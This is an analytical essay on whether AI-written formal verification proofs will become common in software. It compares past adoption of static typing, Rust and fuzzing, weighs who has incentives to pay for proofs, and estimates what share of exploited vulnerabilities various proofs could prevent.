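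Stricter type systems have spread much less. In the online discussion of Kleppmann's forecast, the commenter gizmo686 calls type systems a limited form of formal verification that is already mainstream. When somebody adds that a few languages, such as Haskell, are close to full verification, another commenter replies, "And one can see how quickly they became mainstream..." The commenter blub lost interest in SPARK after seeing how much "ceremony" its code required. AI may change this, since the extra code is less of a burden when agents write it, but so far programmers have preferred type systems that require little extra work, even though they prove little.

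### Memory safety in Android

McCarthy's Lisp managed memory automatically by about 1960, and Java brought memory safety to ordinary business software from 1995. Operating-system programmers kept using C and C++ because they need direct control over memory and predictable speed. Rust, first released in a stable version in 2015, offers that control and speed along with memory safety. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) explains that Java and Kotlin could only complement C and C++ in Google's Android operating system, while Rust is a direct alternative.

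Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 for 2024. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities over about the same period, and Vander Stoep reports that their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025.

The share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it also falls when people find more vulnerabilities of other kinds. If the counts and shares cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 of these other vulnerabilities in 2019 and perhaps as many as 160 in 2024. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than three quarters, but the total may have fallen by only about a third.

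Google achieved this by concentrating on new code, without rewriting most of the old. Suppose a large C++ program has 400 memory flaws. Each year people find and fix a quarter of them, and new code adds another 100, so the number stays at 400. Then the team switches to a memory-safe language for all new code:

```
year:                    0     1     2     3     4     5
flaws at the start:    400   300   225   169   127    95
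found in that year:    100    75    56    42    32    24
```

After five years, people find 24 flaws a year instead of 100, although nobody has rewritten any old code. More than half of the original 400 flaws were in code less than three years old, so preventing new ones matters more than it might seem. Android's count fell similarly, from 223 to fewer than 50 in five years. The real history is more complicated, because Android's developers still write C++, and Google's own Android code didn't gain more Rust than C++ until 2025, and then only slightly more.

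Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google has found one, which it fixed before release. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find vulnerabilities in the Rust code. But even if Google had missed 99 out of every 100, Rust's rate would be one-fiftieth of that for C and C++.

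Rust also seems to have saved developers time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, Google undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes. These comparisons are observational, though many of the same engineers worked in both languages. If they are roughly right, the safer method also took less work, which has so far been true of formal verification only in unusual cases such as lean-zip.

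For memory safety, Rust already comes close to verification by default, since only about 4% of Android's Rust code is marked `unsafe`.

### Fuzzing before and after Heartbleed

Fuzzing began as a class project at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash 25–33% of the standard tools on any version of Unix they tried. Anybody with a computer could have repeated the test, which exposed real bugs in programs people used every day.

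Thirty years later, Miller and other colleagues repeated it. On Linux, 12% of the tools they tested crashed or hung, compared with 15% on macOS and 19% on FreeBSD (Wilson, 2021, *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*). The causes were much the same as before. The few tools written in Rust were no more reliable, since memory safety doesn't stop a program from crashing. Many maintainers still hadn't used fuzzing, although it took little effort and had produced impressive results for decades.

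By the mid-2010s, developers had efficient fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer, and tools called sanitizers could detect memory errors that didn't cause a crash. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) says that fuzzing could have found Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, but that few projects used fuzzing at the time because it took extensive manual effort.

Google responded by doing much of the work itself through a service called OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers supply the entry points, and OSS-Fuzz runs the fuzzers on Google's computers, reports each bug privately and checks the fix. *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reported that the service had already found 150 bugs. One was a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found it a few hours after the faulty change, and the maintainer fixed it within a day. Google also put some pressure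 on participating projects by setting a 90-day deadline, after which it could make a bug public.

Five months later the service had 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, and Google had begun paying projects to join (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By September 2022 it was checking 700 projects. As of May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Since July 2026 it has also attached AI-written patches to eligible reports for C and C++ projects unless the maintainers opt out, a change announced in *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026).

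These totals don't show what share of bugs fuzzing removes. GStreamer, which plays video and audio on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. It had only two fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. The researcher partly blames developers who treat fuzzing as a formality and then feel "protected by Google". People could place the same false confidence in software labeled "verified".

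AI hasn't replaced fuzzing. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months, an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and a fuzzer found 37. Only a quarter of the flaws were the same, although separate experiments put the overlap in what each could find at about 60%. Formal verification is therefore more likely to be used alongside the older methods than to replace them.

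### What made the difference

| Method | Worked by | Common by | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static typing for JavaScript | 2012 | About 2025 | Would have caught 15% of public bugs |
| Memory-safe languages for operating systems | 2015 | About 2025, for new Android code | Over three quarters fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in five years |
| Fuzzing | 1988 | About 2022, for critical open-source libraries | More than 13,000 vulnerabilities found and fixed |

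The dates in the third column are a matter of judgement, and neither Rust nor fuzzing is common in software as a whole. Still, even the quickest of these changes took about ten years. If proofs became cheap in late 2025 and the delay is similar, verification would become common in the mid-2030s. Agents could shorten the delay by doing the conversion work, but they can't make maintainers review patches faster.

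Teams could adopt all three methods gradually, by adding types to one file, writing one new component in Rust or fuzzing one library without touching the rest of their code. The forms that spread also required little work from developers. Fuzzing is the clearest example. It had early successes in 1990 but became common among important libraries only after Google began doing most of the work for free.

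Each method also had the backing of a large company that wanted the result for itself. Microsoft had large JavaScript programs to maintain, and Google depends on Android and open-source libraries. A single shock sped up the adoption of fuzzing, while TypeScript spread without one. Memory-safe languages spread in response to a long series of memory-safety flaws and, later, pressure from governments.

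After a shock, people tend to adopt whichever method is ready. Google paid for fuzzing after Heartbleed, and managers called for more tests after the Ariane 5 explosion. The large number of flaws that AI is now finding could be the shock that leads people to adopt verification. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months and had people review only about 6,000 of them. But Anthropic responded by launching a free scanner, which finds more bugs and doesn't supply proofs.

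### How formal verification scores in late 2026

The answer depends heavily on what people want to prove:

| Condition | Crash-freedom of shared libraries | Functional correctness of ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adoption | Met: one entry point at a time | Partly met: one rule at a time, if callers meet its preconditions |
| Little effort for developers | Mostly met: existing fuzz tests serve as specifications, but people must review patches | Not met: somebody has to decide what the program should do |
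| Free service or default setting | Partly met: Theorem offers free proofs, but no service covers every release | Not met |
| Visible early wins | Met: hundreds of bugs in libraries that had been through years of fuzzing | Partly met: Signal and lean-zip, which are not ordinary business software |
| A shock | Partly met: AI is finding flaws faster than people can fix them | Not met |
| A large sponsor | Met: Anthropic has paid for the largest project | Partly met: sponsors have mostly chosen cryptography and other critical code |

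Critical components fall between the two columns, and Lean's presentation gives two encouraging examples. In a commercial service, Amazon uses SampCert, a verified program that protects people's privacy by adding random noise to statistics. For one kind of noise, SampCert is more than twice as fast as a common unverified alternative. Microsoft's SymCrypt team verifies Rust code as its engineers normally write it, and Son Ho, who works on the project, says they are verifying code faster than they can write it.

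The lack of a free service is probably the easiest condition to fix. A company could add proofs to OSS-Fuzz, which already has the entry points and a way to reach maintainers. The company would have to keep paying, though, because each new version would need a new proof. So far, most money for verification has gone to individual projects. The non-profit that develops Lean employs 20 engineers, and many of Lean's 250,000 installations probably belong to people doing mathematics.

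The six conditions come from three methods that succeeded. Some methods that never caught on may have met most of them too, so meeting the conditions may not be enough for a method to become common.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Static typing, memory-safe languages and fuzzing need little or no specification for each program. Type annotations are specific to each program, but they specify only what kind of value goes where. Developers could therefore adopt all three without first agreeing on what their software should do.

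Crash-freedom proofs share this advantage, so the three precedents support the modest forecast about shared libraries fairly well. Functional proofs lack it because each program needs its own specification. The strategy that worked for Android also transfers less easily to functional proofs. A Rust compiler can check new code function by function, but a functional proof about new code often requires a description of what the old code does, and nobody may have written one.

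The JavaScript study shows how much is at stake. TypeScript and Flow together caught 63 of the 400 bugs. Of the 337 they missed, Gao and colleagues classify 78% as failures to implement the specification:

```
337 × 0.78 ≈ 263 bugs
263 / 400  ≈ 66% of the whole sample
```

In about two thirds of the bugs, the program did something its developers hadn't intended. The sample leaves out mistakes that developers caught before sharing their code, so the proportion among all mistakes is probably lower. A functional proof could prevent these bugs, while the three older methods mostly can't, but somebody would first have to write down what the program is meant to do.

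## Who has a reason to pay for proofs

Somebody would also have to pay for that work, and the company that ships a program often has little reason to. Kleppmann calls bugs a negative externality, the economists' term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The argument that cheap proofs won't be enough goes like this:

1. When software fails, its users suffer most of the loss.
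2. Buyers can't tell reliable software from unreliable software, so they won't pay extra for reliability.
3. The first usable product often wins the market, because customers who have adopted it find it expensive to switch.
4. A company that spends time and money on proofs therefore reaches the market later, with higher costs and no higher price.

The second step comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Ross Anderson applied this reasoning to computer security in 2001.

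Cheap AI proofs weaken only the fourth step, and only in part, because specifications and upkeep still cost money. But proofs might also help with the second step. A seller can publish a theorem and its proof, and any buyer can run the proof checker. Few buyers could judge what the theorem means, but "proved crash-free" might become a label they ask for.

### What one outage cost its maker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Crash-freedom proofs are meant to rule out crashes like these. Because CrowdStrike publishes its financial accounts, the case also shows how much of the loss falls on the software's maker and how much on its users.

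The World Economic Forum's *Understanding complexity in cyberspace* gives an estimate of $5 billion for total losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Cybersecurity Dive cites a projection of $860 million in direct losses for large American airlines. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Delta's contract limited how much it could claim.

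CrowdStrike recorded costs for the outage in two financial years, after subtracting what it expected from insurers:

```
$60.1 million + $117.7 million = $177.8 million
$177.8 million / $5 billion    ≈ 3.6%
```

The figure covers items such as legal fees, repairs and extra testing, but it seems to leave out the value of the deals CrowdStrike offered to keep customers. Lawsuits may also raise the cost. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, from a March 2026 filing, reports that courts had dismissed suits by investors and airline passengers, but the passengers had appealed and part of Delta's suit was continuing.

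If the company in the earlier example bore 3.6% of the losses, a proof that prevented $200,000 in losses would save it about $7,000. That is less than the $10,000 the AI-written proof would cost it, not counting the specification.

The fall in CrowdStrike's share price is the best evidence on the other side. SecurityWeek reported that the shares fell by about 25% after the outage, taking more than $20 billion off the company's value. Managers who own shares have a strong reason to avoid such a loss. But investors were presumably expecting customers to leave, and few seem to have done so. Two years later, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that quarterly revenue had grown by 26% in a year and that it was keeping more of its customers. One company can't represent a whole industry, and a smaller one might not have survived, but this case fits the first step of the argument well.

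### European law

Two EU laws move some of the cost of failures back to manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to another device or a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

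The main duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess whether each product meets the Act's security requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years (Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Some products that are especially important for security may need an outside assessment (Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*). Products already on the market by that date are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still apply (Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026)).

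The Act doesn't require proofs. A manufacturer could include one in its documents, but test results would also be enough. The reporting duty may have more effect, because having to report within 24 hours gives a company a new reason to prevent memory errors. However, it could use Rust or fuzzing for that instead of proofs.

The second law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A contract can't remove their right to compensation. The directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, but member states must first write it into national law. By August, three had finished and twelve had drafts,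 according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Property and data that people use only for work don't count. If a faulty heating controller lets a family's pipes freeze and burst, the family can claim for the damage to the house. An airline that has to cancel thousands of flights can't claim anything, so the directive would have covered very little of the $5 billion.

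A proof doesn't exempt a manufacturer from liability, but it could help in court. If a case is too technically complicated for the injured person to prove, and a defect seems likely, the court must presume that there was one. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, and a checked proof about the function in question would be good evidence if the theorem covers what went wrong.

Cheap proofs could also hurt manufacturers that don't use them. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time (Finland doesn't allow this defence). That would be harder to argue if an AI system could have found the defect by attempting a proof. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a verified competitor wouldn't by itself make an unverified program defective. Courts haven't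 yet had the chance to decide such questions.

The directive exempts free, non-commercial open-source software. But a company that builds a faulty library into a commercial product is liable for the damage, even if a volunteer wrote the library. This gives companies a reason to share the cost of verifying the libraries they all use.

### American guidance and purchasing

The US federal government has mostly given advice. A 2024 White House report presented formal methods, the wider field that includes formal verification, as a complement to memory-safe languages. Industrial Cyber's *ONCD report outlines path to enhanced cybersecurity* describes how the White House also hoped that better measures of software quality would change what the market rewards. According to the White House's *Readout* (2024), the government's cybersecurity priorities for the 2026 budget included formal methods.

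The more specific advice is about programming languages. TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* reports that officials wanted manufacturers to either use a memory-safe language or publish a plan for removing memory flaws by January 1, 2026. In June 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA again urged companies to plan to adopt memory-safe languages without rewriting all their old code. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls such languages the most comprehensive protection against these flaws. A company that follows this advice will probably choose Rust before it considers formal proofs.

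Government purchasing could influence suppliers more than advice does, because suppliers want the contracts. Until January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices. Vought's memo *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended this requirement and called the process "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides for itself what to ask for, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. The old statements didn't involve proofs, so ending them didn't directly affect verification. But the government gave up a rule that it could have extended to proofs once they became cheap. An agency can still ask for a proof, although the memo doesn't suggest it.

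### Where a proof already replaces other work

Aviation companies benefit more directly from proofs. Regulators expect makers of airliner software to follow the DO-178C standard, which sets objectives that companies mostly meet through reviews and tests. A supplement from 2011, DO-333, lets them meet some of these objectives with formal proofs instead. They have to justify the assumptions behind the proofs and still run some tests on the real hardware.

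A proof is therefore worth at least the cost of the tests it replaces, and the company saves that money even if the software would never have failed. The company also has to show that its verification tools are reliable, which should be easier for a small proof checker than for the AI system that wrote the proof. Still, permission to replace tests with proofs hasn't been enough to make proofs normal practice. Kleppmann notes that formal methods are uncommon in industry, even among engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices.

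Security certification offers a similar reward to fewer companies. Common Criteria, an international standard, has seven levels of assurance, and the top two require formal models of a product's security rules or design. Makers of smart cards and military equipment sometimes need these levels to sell their products. Most other software has no such certificate, and even the highest level doesn't require a proof about every line of code.

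Insurers could put the same pressure on ordinary companies by charging less for verified software. None seems to do so yet, and they would need data on how often verified programs fail. Hardly any such data exist. At present, insurance may weaken the incentive to verify software. CrowdStrike, for example, described its settlements with customers as immaterial and expected its insurers to cover all of them.

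### Companies with reasons of their own

Some companies, such as cloud providers, bear much of the cost of their own bugs because they run the software they write. A flaw that exposes one customer's data to another threatens a cloud provider's whole business, which helps explain why Amazon paid for so much of the Rust work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that verification also gave Amazon's engineers the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky. Faster programs save a cloud provider money every day, and these savings show up in its accounts, unlike the losses it avoids by preventing a disaster.

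Chipmakers face expensive recalls. Intel set aside $475 million to replace its faulty Pentium processors, more than twice the cost CrowdStrike has recorded for its outage. When software fails, the maker publishes an update and the customers do most of the repair work.

People buy cryptography for its security, so a proof is also a selling point. Blockchain developers perhaps have the most urgent reason to pay for proofs, because anyone can read the programs that hold their customers' money, a thief can empty an account in minutes, and the developers often can't reverse the payment. But developers who fear theft should also worry about what their proofs leave out, as the KelpDAO case showed.

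AI companies have a different motive. They want customers to use more AI-written code than people can read, and they can sell more of it if proofs let customers accept code without reading it. They can also sell the proofs, which take an enormous number of tokens to write, and use large verification projects to advertise what their models can do.

The largest projects of 2026 were funded for these reasons, which may not last as long as the software does. A company that has shown its model can verify a library gains much less from verifying the next version. Customers who want a proof with every release will probably have to pay for it themselves.

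### Developers' habits and skills

Kleppmann expects culture to become the main obstacle, and some verified programs have struggled to find users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted internet connections, but few people use it. Developers who wanted to switch from OpenSSL would have to rewrite their own programs because the two offer different functions. Firefox did adopt verified cryptography from HACL*, but had difficulties because the machine-generated code didn't match the style of the rest of the browser.

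The other obstacle is a lack of skills. Galois compares verification to a "guild craft" whose practitioners write in languages that few outsiders understand. Developers hesitate to rely on code that they can't debug or change, and operators of power stations and hospitals are often reluctant to install even urgent security patches.

AI agents could make much of this matter less. An agent can rewrite verified code to fit an existing program and its style. It could also run a prover as routinely as it now runs a compiler, without the developer asking or knowing how the prover works. The makers of a few popular coding agents could then bring proofs to millions of programmers by changing a default setting, which is much easier than retraining the programmers.

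Nobody seems to have measured how often agents use provers unasked. Claude found bugs in Anthropic's own software kit with verification tools, but Boris Cherny had told it to use them. It seems feasible for agents to run a prover by default when the goal is only proving that code won't crash. To prove more than that, the agent would have to propose its own specification, and a busy developer would probably approve it unread. Developers would need less skill at writing proofs and more at stating what they want the software to do.

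### The losses compared with the cost

For society as a whole, the case for paying is much stronger than for most companies. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They published the estimate through GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. It has three parts:

- about $200 billion that criminals take from individuals
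- about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on responding to attacks
- about $100 billion that organisations spend on defence

The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the report gives a narrower range of $200–550 billion. A rough check gives a similar answer. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If that was a tenth of American losses, and the world's losses are 3.8 times America's, in proportion to its economy, the world total is about $630 billion. If it was 90%, the total is only about $70 billion. NIST, the US standards agency, has a high estimate of $770 billion for American industries alone, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

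Proofs could not save all of the $500 billion. Much of it is fraud in which criminals persuade people to send them money, which doesn't require any software to fail. Organisations would also keep spending on defence. But the estimate leaves out lost business, stolen trade secrets and accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage.

Suppose that software flaws cause a tenth of the $400 billion in losses and response costs, and that verifying widely shared code would prevent a tenth of that. Both shares are guesses. The saving would be $4 billion a year, to set against Theorem's $134 million for verifying most of the Nix collection, or $3.4 billion if proofs get cheaper more slowly:

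| Cybercrime costs per year | Saving per year | Time to recover $134 million | Time to recover $3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.8 billion | 2 months | 4 years |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 12 days | 10 months |
| $1 trillion | $8 billion | 6 days | 5 months |

These times leave out the cost of keeping the proofs up to date, but the investment looks good even in the worst case. But the savings would go to millions of people and businesses, each of whom would benefit just as much if somebody else paid. A funder also could not easily show that the money had worked, because Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too poor to detect small changes in total damage, and $4 billion is less than 1% of $500 billion.

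Governments and charities exist partly to fund work like this, and they already fund some of it. DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid for the work on the helicopter that attackers couldn't take over. The British research agency ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million to develop the kind of guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. According to Galois, RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology both conceived and funded the WireGuard project. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend potentially billions of dollars on making society more resilient to AI, though verification would compete with many other uses for that money.

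These funders pay for a proof directly, which almost no law or insurer does. But they mostly pay for research and demonstrations that end after a few years, not for upkeep.

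## What widespread verification would change in software security

AI now finds security flaws faster than people can fix them, which gives funders a new reason to care about proofs. Software makers and researchers had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 50,000 in all of 2025 (The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other AI models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined (Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*).

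Attackers had used 1,363 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks, counted 884 flaws that attackers first used in 2025. Attacks therefore seem to be rising too, though more slowly than discoveries, but the two counts may use different criteria.

In October 2026, researchers disclosed two old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind up to 70% of websites. The flaws let attackers read passwords from a server's memory and sometimes run their own code on the server. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026) says that researchers using an OpenAI model found the problem before hackers could exploit it. But Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempted attacks four days before the announcement. After the announcement, attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands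 within minutes, and later to millions.

Patching in a hurry is also risky. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American air traffic system within a week. Microsoft partly blamed a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, according to an Associated Press report in The Vindicator, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Officials found no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Security experts told Reuters that rushed patches were probably a major factor, since companies often install them within hours and without full testing. The causes of several outages remain unclear.

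### When a proof ends the contest

Anthropic argued that AI finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough, and gave this as its reason for working on proofs with Theorem. Galois adds that attackers need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all.

Suppose `k` flaws remain after the defenders have finished searching, and an attacker has a chance `q` of finding each one, independently of the others:

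```
chance that the attacker finds at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

10 flaws left, q = 10%:    65%
10 flaws left, q = 50%:    99.9%
1 flaw left,   q = 10%:    10%
1 flaw left,   q = 50%:    50%
no flaws left, any q:      0%
```

Better AI models raise `q`, which changes every line except the last. Patching may also reduce the number of flaws to zero, but the defenders would never know that it had. A proof shows that no flaw violates the property it covers, however skilled the attacker is.

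Defenders can run the best models on their code before releasing it, which attackers usually can't, so Galois, which sells verification, goes too far when it says that defenders lose a race to find bugs. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. But defenders keep their advantage only while their models are about as good as the attackers', and the protection a proof gives doesn't depend on how the models compare.

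A proof ends the contest only under certain conditions:

- The proved property rules out what the attacker wants to do.
- The theorem covers every way the attacker can reach the code, not just the calls in one fuzz test.
- The real machine behaves as the environment model describes.
- The people under attack run the version that has the proof.

A proof of memory safety for PHP would probably have ruled out flaws that expose a server's memory. But more than five million internet addresses run PHP, many of them on versions too old to receive patches, and those wouldn't receive a verified release either. Even when a supplier is known for verification, users would still need to check that the proof covers the relevant flaws and that they are running the verified version. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a verification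 company.

### Which attacks each guarantee stops

Many attacks never make a program crash or misuse memory. In an injection attack, the attacker types part of a command where the program expects ordinary text. Suppose a shop's website builds its database commands like this:

```
command = "show orders where customer = '" + name + "'"

name is  Smith             show orders where customer = 'Smith'
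name is  x' or 'a' = 'a    show orders where customer = 'x' or 'a' = 'a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the second command shows everybody's orders. The program exits normally, so a proof that it never crashes would still succeed. Ruling out the attack requires a proof that whatever a customer types can change only the name in the command. That rule doesn't depend on what the shop sells, so thousands of programs could use it. But the shop has to supply any rule about which employees may see which orders.

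| Vulnerability | Example | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error | A crafted file makes a program overwrite its own memory | Memory safety or crash-freedom |
| Injection | A customer's name changes a database command | A proof of one rule that many programs can share |
| Broken access control | A user opens another user's records | A functional proof, with rules about who may see what |
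| Cryptographic misuse | A program reuses a random number that is safe only once | A proof that the program meets the cryptographic library's preconditions |
| Timing leak | An attacker works out a key from how long a calculation takes | A proof that compares runs, with a model of the processor's timing |
| Misconfiguration | An administrator makes private files public | A check of the settings in each installation |
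| Stolen credentials | An attacker logs in with an employee's password | No proof about the code, which works as intended |
| Malicious dependency | A component sends customers' data to its author | A proof that limits everything the program may do, including which computers it contacts |

### How many exploited flaws proofs could have stopped

The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Aviatrix (2026), a network security company, analysed all 1,612 entries up to June 2026, of which 1,236 had a recorded type. Its counts can be grouped by the kind of proof each type would need, though the grouping involves some judgement:

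| What would have stopped the flaw | Types of flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-freedom, including no arithmetic overflow | Memory and integer errors | 32.5% |
| Rules that many programs can share | Injection, path traversal, unsafe deserialization | 34.7% |
| Rules written for each program | Access control, input validation, information disclosure, privilege escalation | 27.5% |
| Unclear | Other types | 5.3% |

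In path traversal, an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the permitted folder. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds data that an attacker sent and runs code hidden in it.

Crash-freedom proofs could therefore have stopped at most about a third of these flaws. In a more recent sample, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) attributes a smaller share, 32 of 182 flaws (18%), to three kinds of memory error. This share is a minimum, because the list covers only the ten highest-ranked weaknesses and the rest of the sample may include other memory errors.

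Both figures are far below the one in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, which attributes 70% of all vulnerabilities to memory errors. That share fits some large C and C++ programs, and Android's was even higher in 2019. But attackers also target web applications, which are mostly written in memory-safe languages.

Fuller proofs could stop many more. Suppose they prevented all the flaws in the first group, four fifths of the second and half of the third. These fractions are guesses that allow for missing or faulty specifications:

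```
32.5% + 0.8 × 34.7% + 0.5 × 27.5% ≈ 74%
```

Getting near 74% would require proofs for nearly all software that attackers can reach, including ordinary business software. The second group is the most promising target after crash-freedom because it is slightly larger than the first and needs few new specifications.

The catalogue is incomplete. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports a security company's finding that it misses most attacks on open-source software, where proofs are likely to come first. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) gives attacks on authentication and authorization as an example of those that are hard to detect, so access control flaws may account for a larger share of attacks than the catalogue suggests. The catalogue also covers only flaws in products, so it leaves out break-ins that used only a stolen password. Proofs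 would therefore prevent a smaller share of all break-ins than of the flaws in the catalogue.

### Attackers will move to what is unproved

Removing a third of exploited flaws would reduce attacks by less than a third, because attackers would switch to other flaws. Many are available, since Aviatrix found that attackers had used only about 0.8% of the flaws published since 2021.

If breaking into a company through a memory error costs an attacker $10,000 and the next cheapest way in, an injection flaw, costs $12,000, a crash-freedom proof raises the cost of an attack by only $2,000. If the next cheapest way in costs $500,000, the same proof may end the attacks. Crash-freedom is therefore worth most for programs that give attackers few other ways in, such as the phone software that opens pictures before the owner touches anything. It is worth much less for a website with careless access rules,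 especially now that AI can also find logic bugs.

Attackers can also bypass a proof by exploiting hardware. Software proofs usually assume that memory keeps its contents until the program changes them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The proof remains valid, but its assumption about memory no longer holds. Better hardware can fix this, but replacing hardware takes much longer than updating a program.

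### Old code and failed proofs

Most of the software that attackers can reach will be unverified for years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests, from limited data on proofs written by hand, that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. The seL4 team thinks it could repeat its proof of about 10,000 lines in 8 person-years, which gives:

```
effort in person-years = 8 × (lines / 10,000)²

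50,000 lines:              8 × 5²    = 200
Linux, 40 million lines:   8 × 4000² = 128 million
```

Even if AI did the work ten thousand times as fast as people, verifying Linux would take 12,800 person-years. This estimate assumes that effort grows with the square of code size, which may not hold for AI-written proofs or for simpler properties such as crash-freedom. But verifying Linux in parts will clearly be easier than verifying it whole.

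Some old code can't be verified with today's tools. Banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, a business language from 1959 that exists in many incompatible versions. Researchers who tried to define it formally in the 1990s covered only about 40% of it. Old flaws can also remain dangerous for years. By Aviatrix's count, CISA added 74 flaws to its catalogue ten or more years after their disclosure, although attackers may have started using them much earlier.

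Failed proofs could help attackers somewhat during this period. Anthropic is publishing specifications for libraries it could not prove correct. These show attackers roughly where to look, but not whether a bug exists or which input triggers it, and attackers can run their own models on the same public code. Detailed notes from a failed attempt would be more dangerous because they may identify the exact step where the proof fails.

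Verification projects could keep their notes on failed proofs secret, without hiding that the notes exist, by at first publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the text. Anthropic does this with reports of vulnerabilities that Claude finds. Nobody can work out a report from its hash, but once the report is public, anyone can check that the two match.

Fixes probably reveal more to attackers than failed proofs do. A patch shows them what was wrong with the old version, and the attacks on PHP multiplied within minutes of the announcement. A campaign to verify hundreds of libraries would produce many such patches, and people who didn't install them would be at greater risk for a while.

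### What else the same money could buy

Theorem's $134 million estimate for verifying most of the Nix collection is close to what Anthropic has committed to finding and fixing flaws through Project Glasswing. Anthropic is giving companies and open-source projects up to $100 million in credits to scan critical software with Claude Mythos Preview.

Patching works on every kind of software flaw and needs no specification. In VulnCheck's data, 62% of the flaws that attackers first used in 2025 had their first known attack more than a month after publication. Installing every patch within a month could have stopped those attacks, which is about twice the share that crash-freedom proofs could have prevented. For another 29%, attacks began on or before the day of publication, so no patching schedule would have been fast enough. These figures are from 2025, and AI is probably shortening the time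 attackers need.

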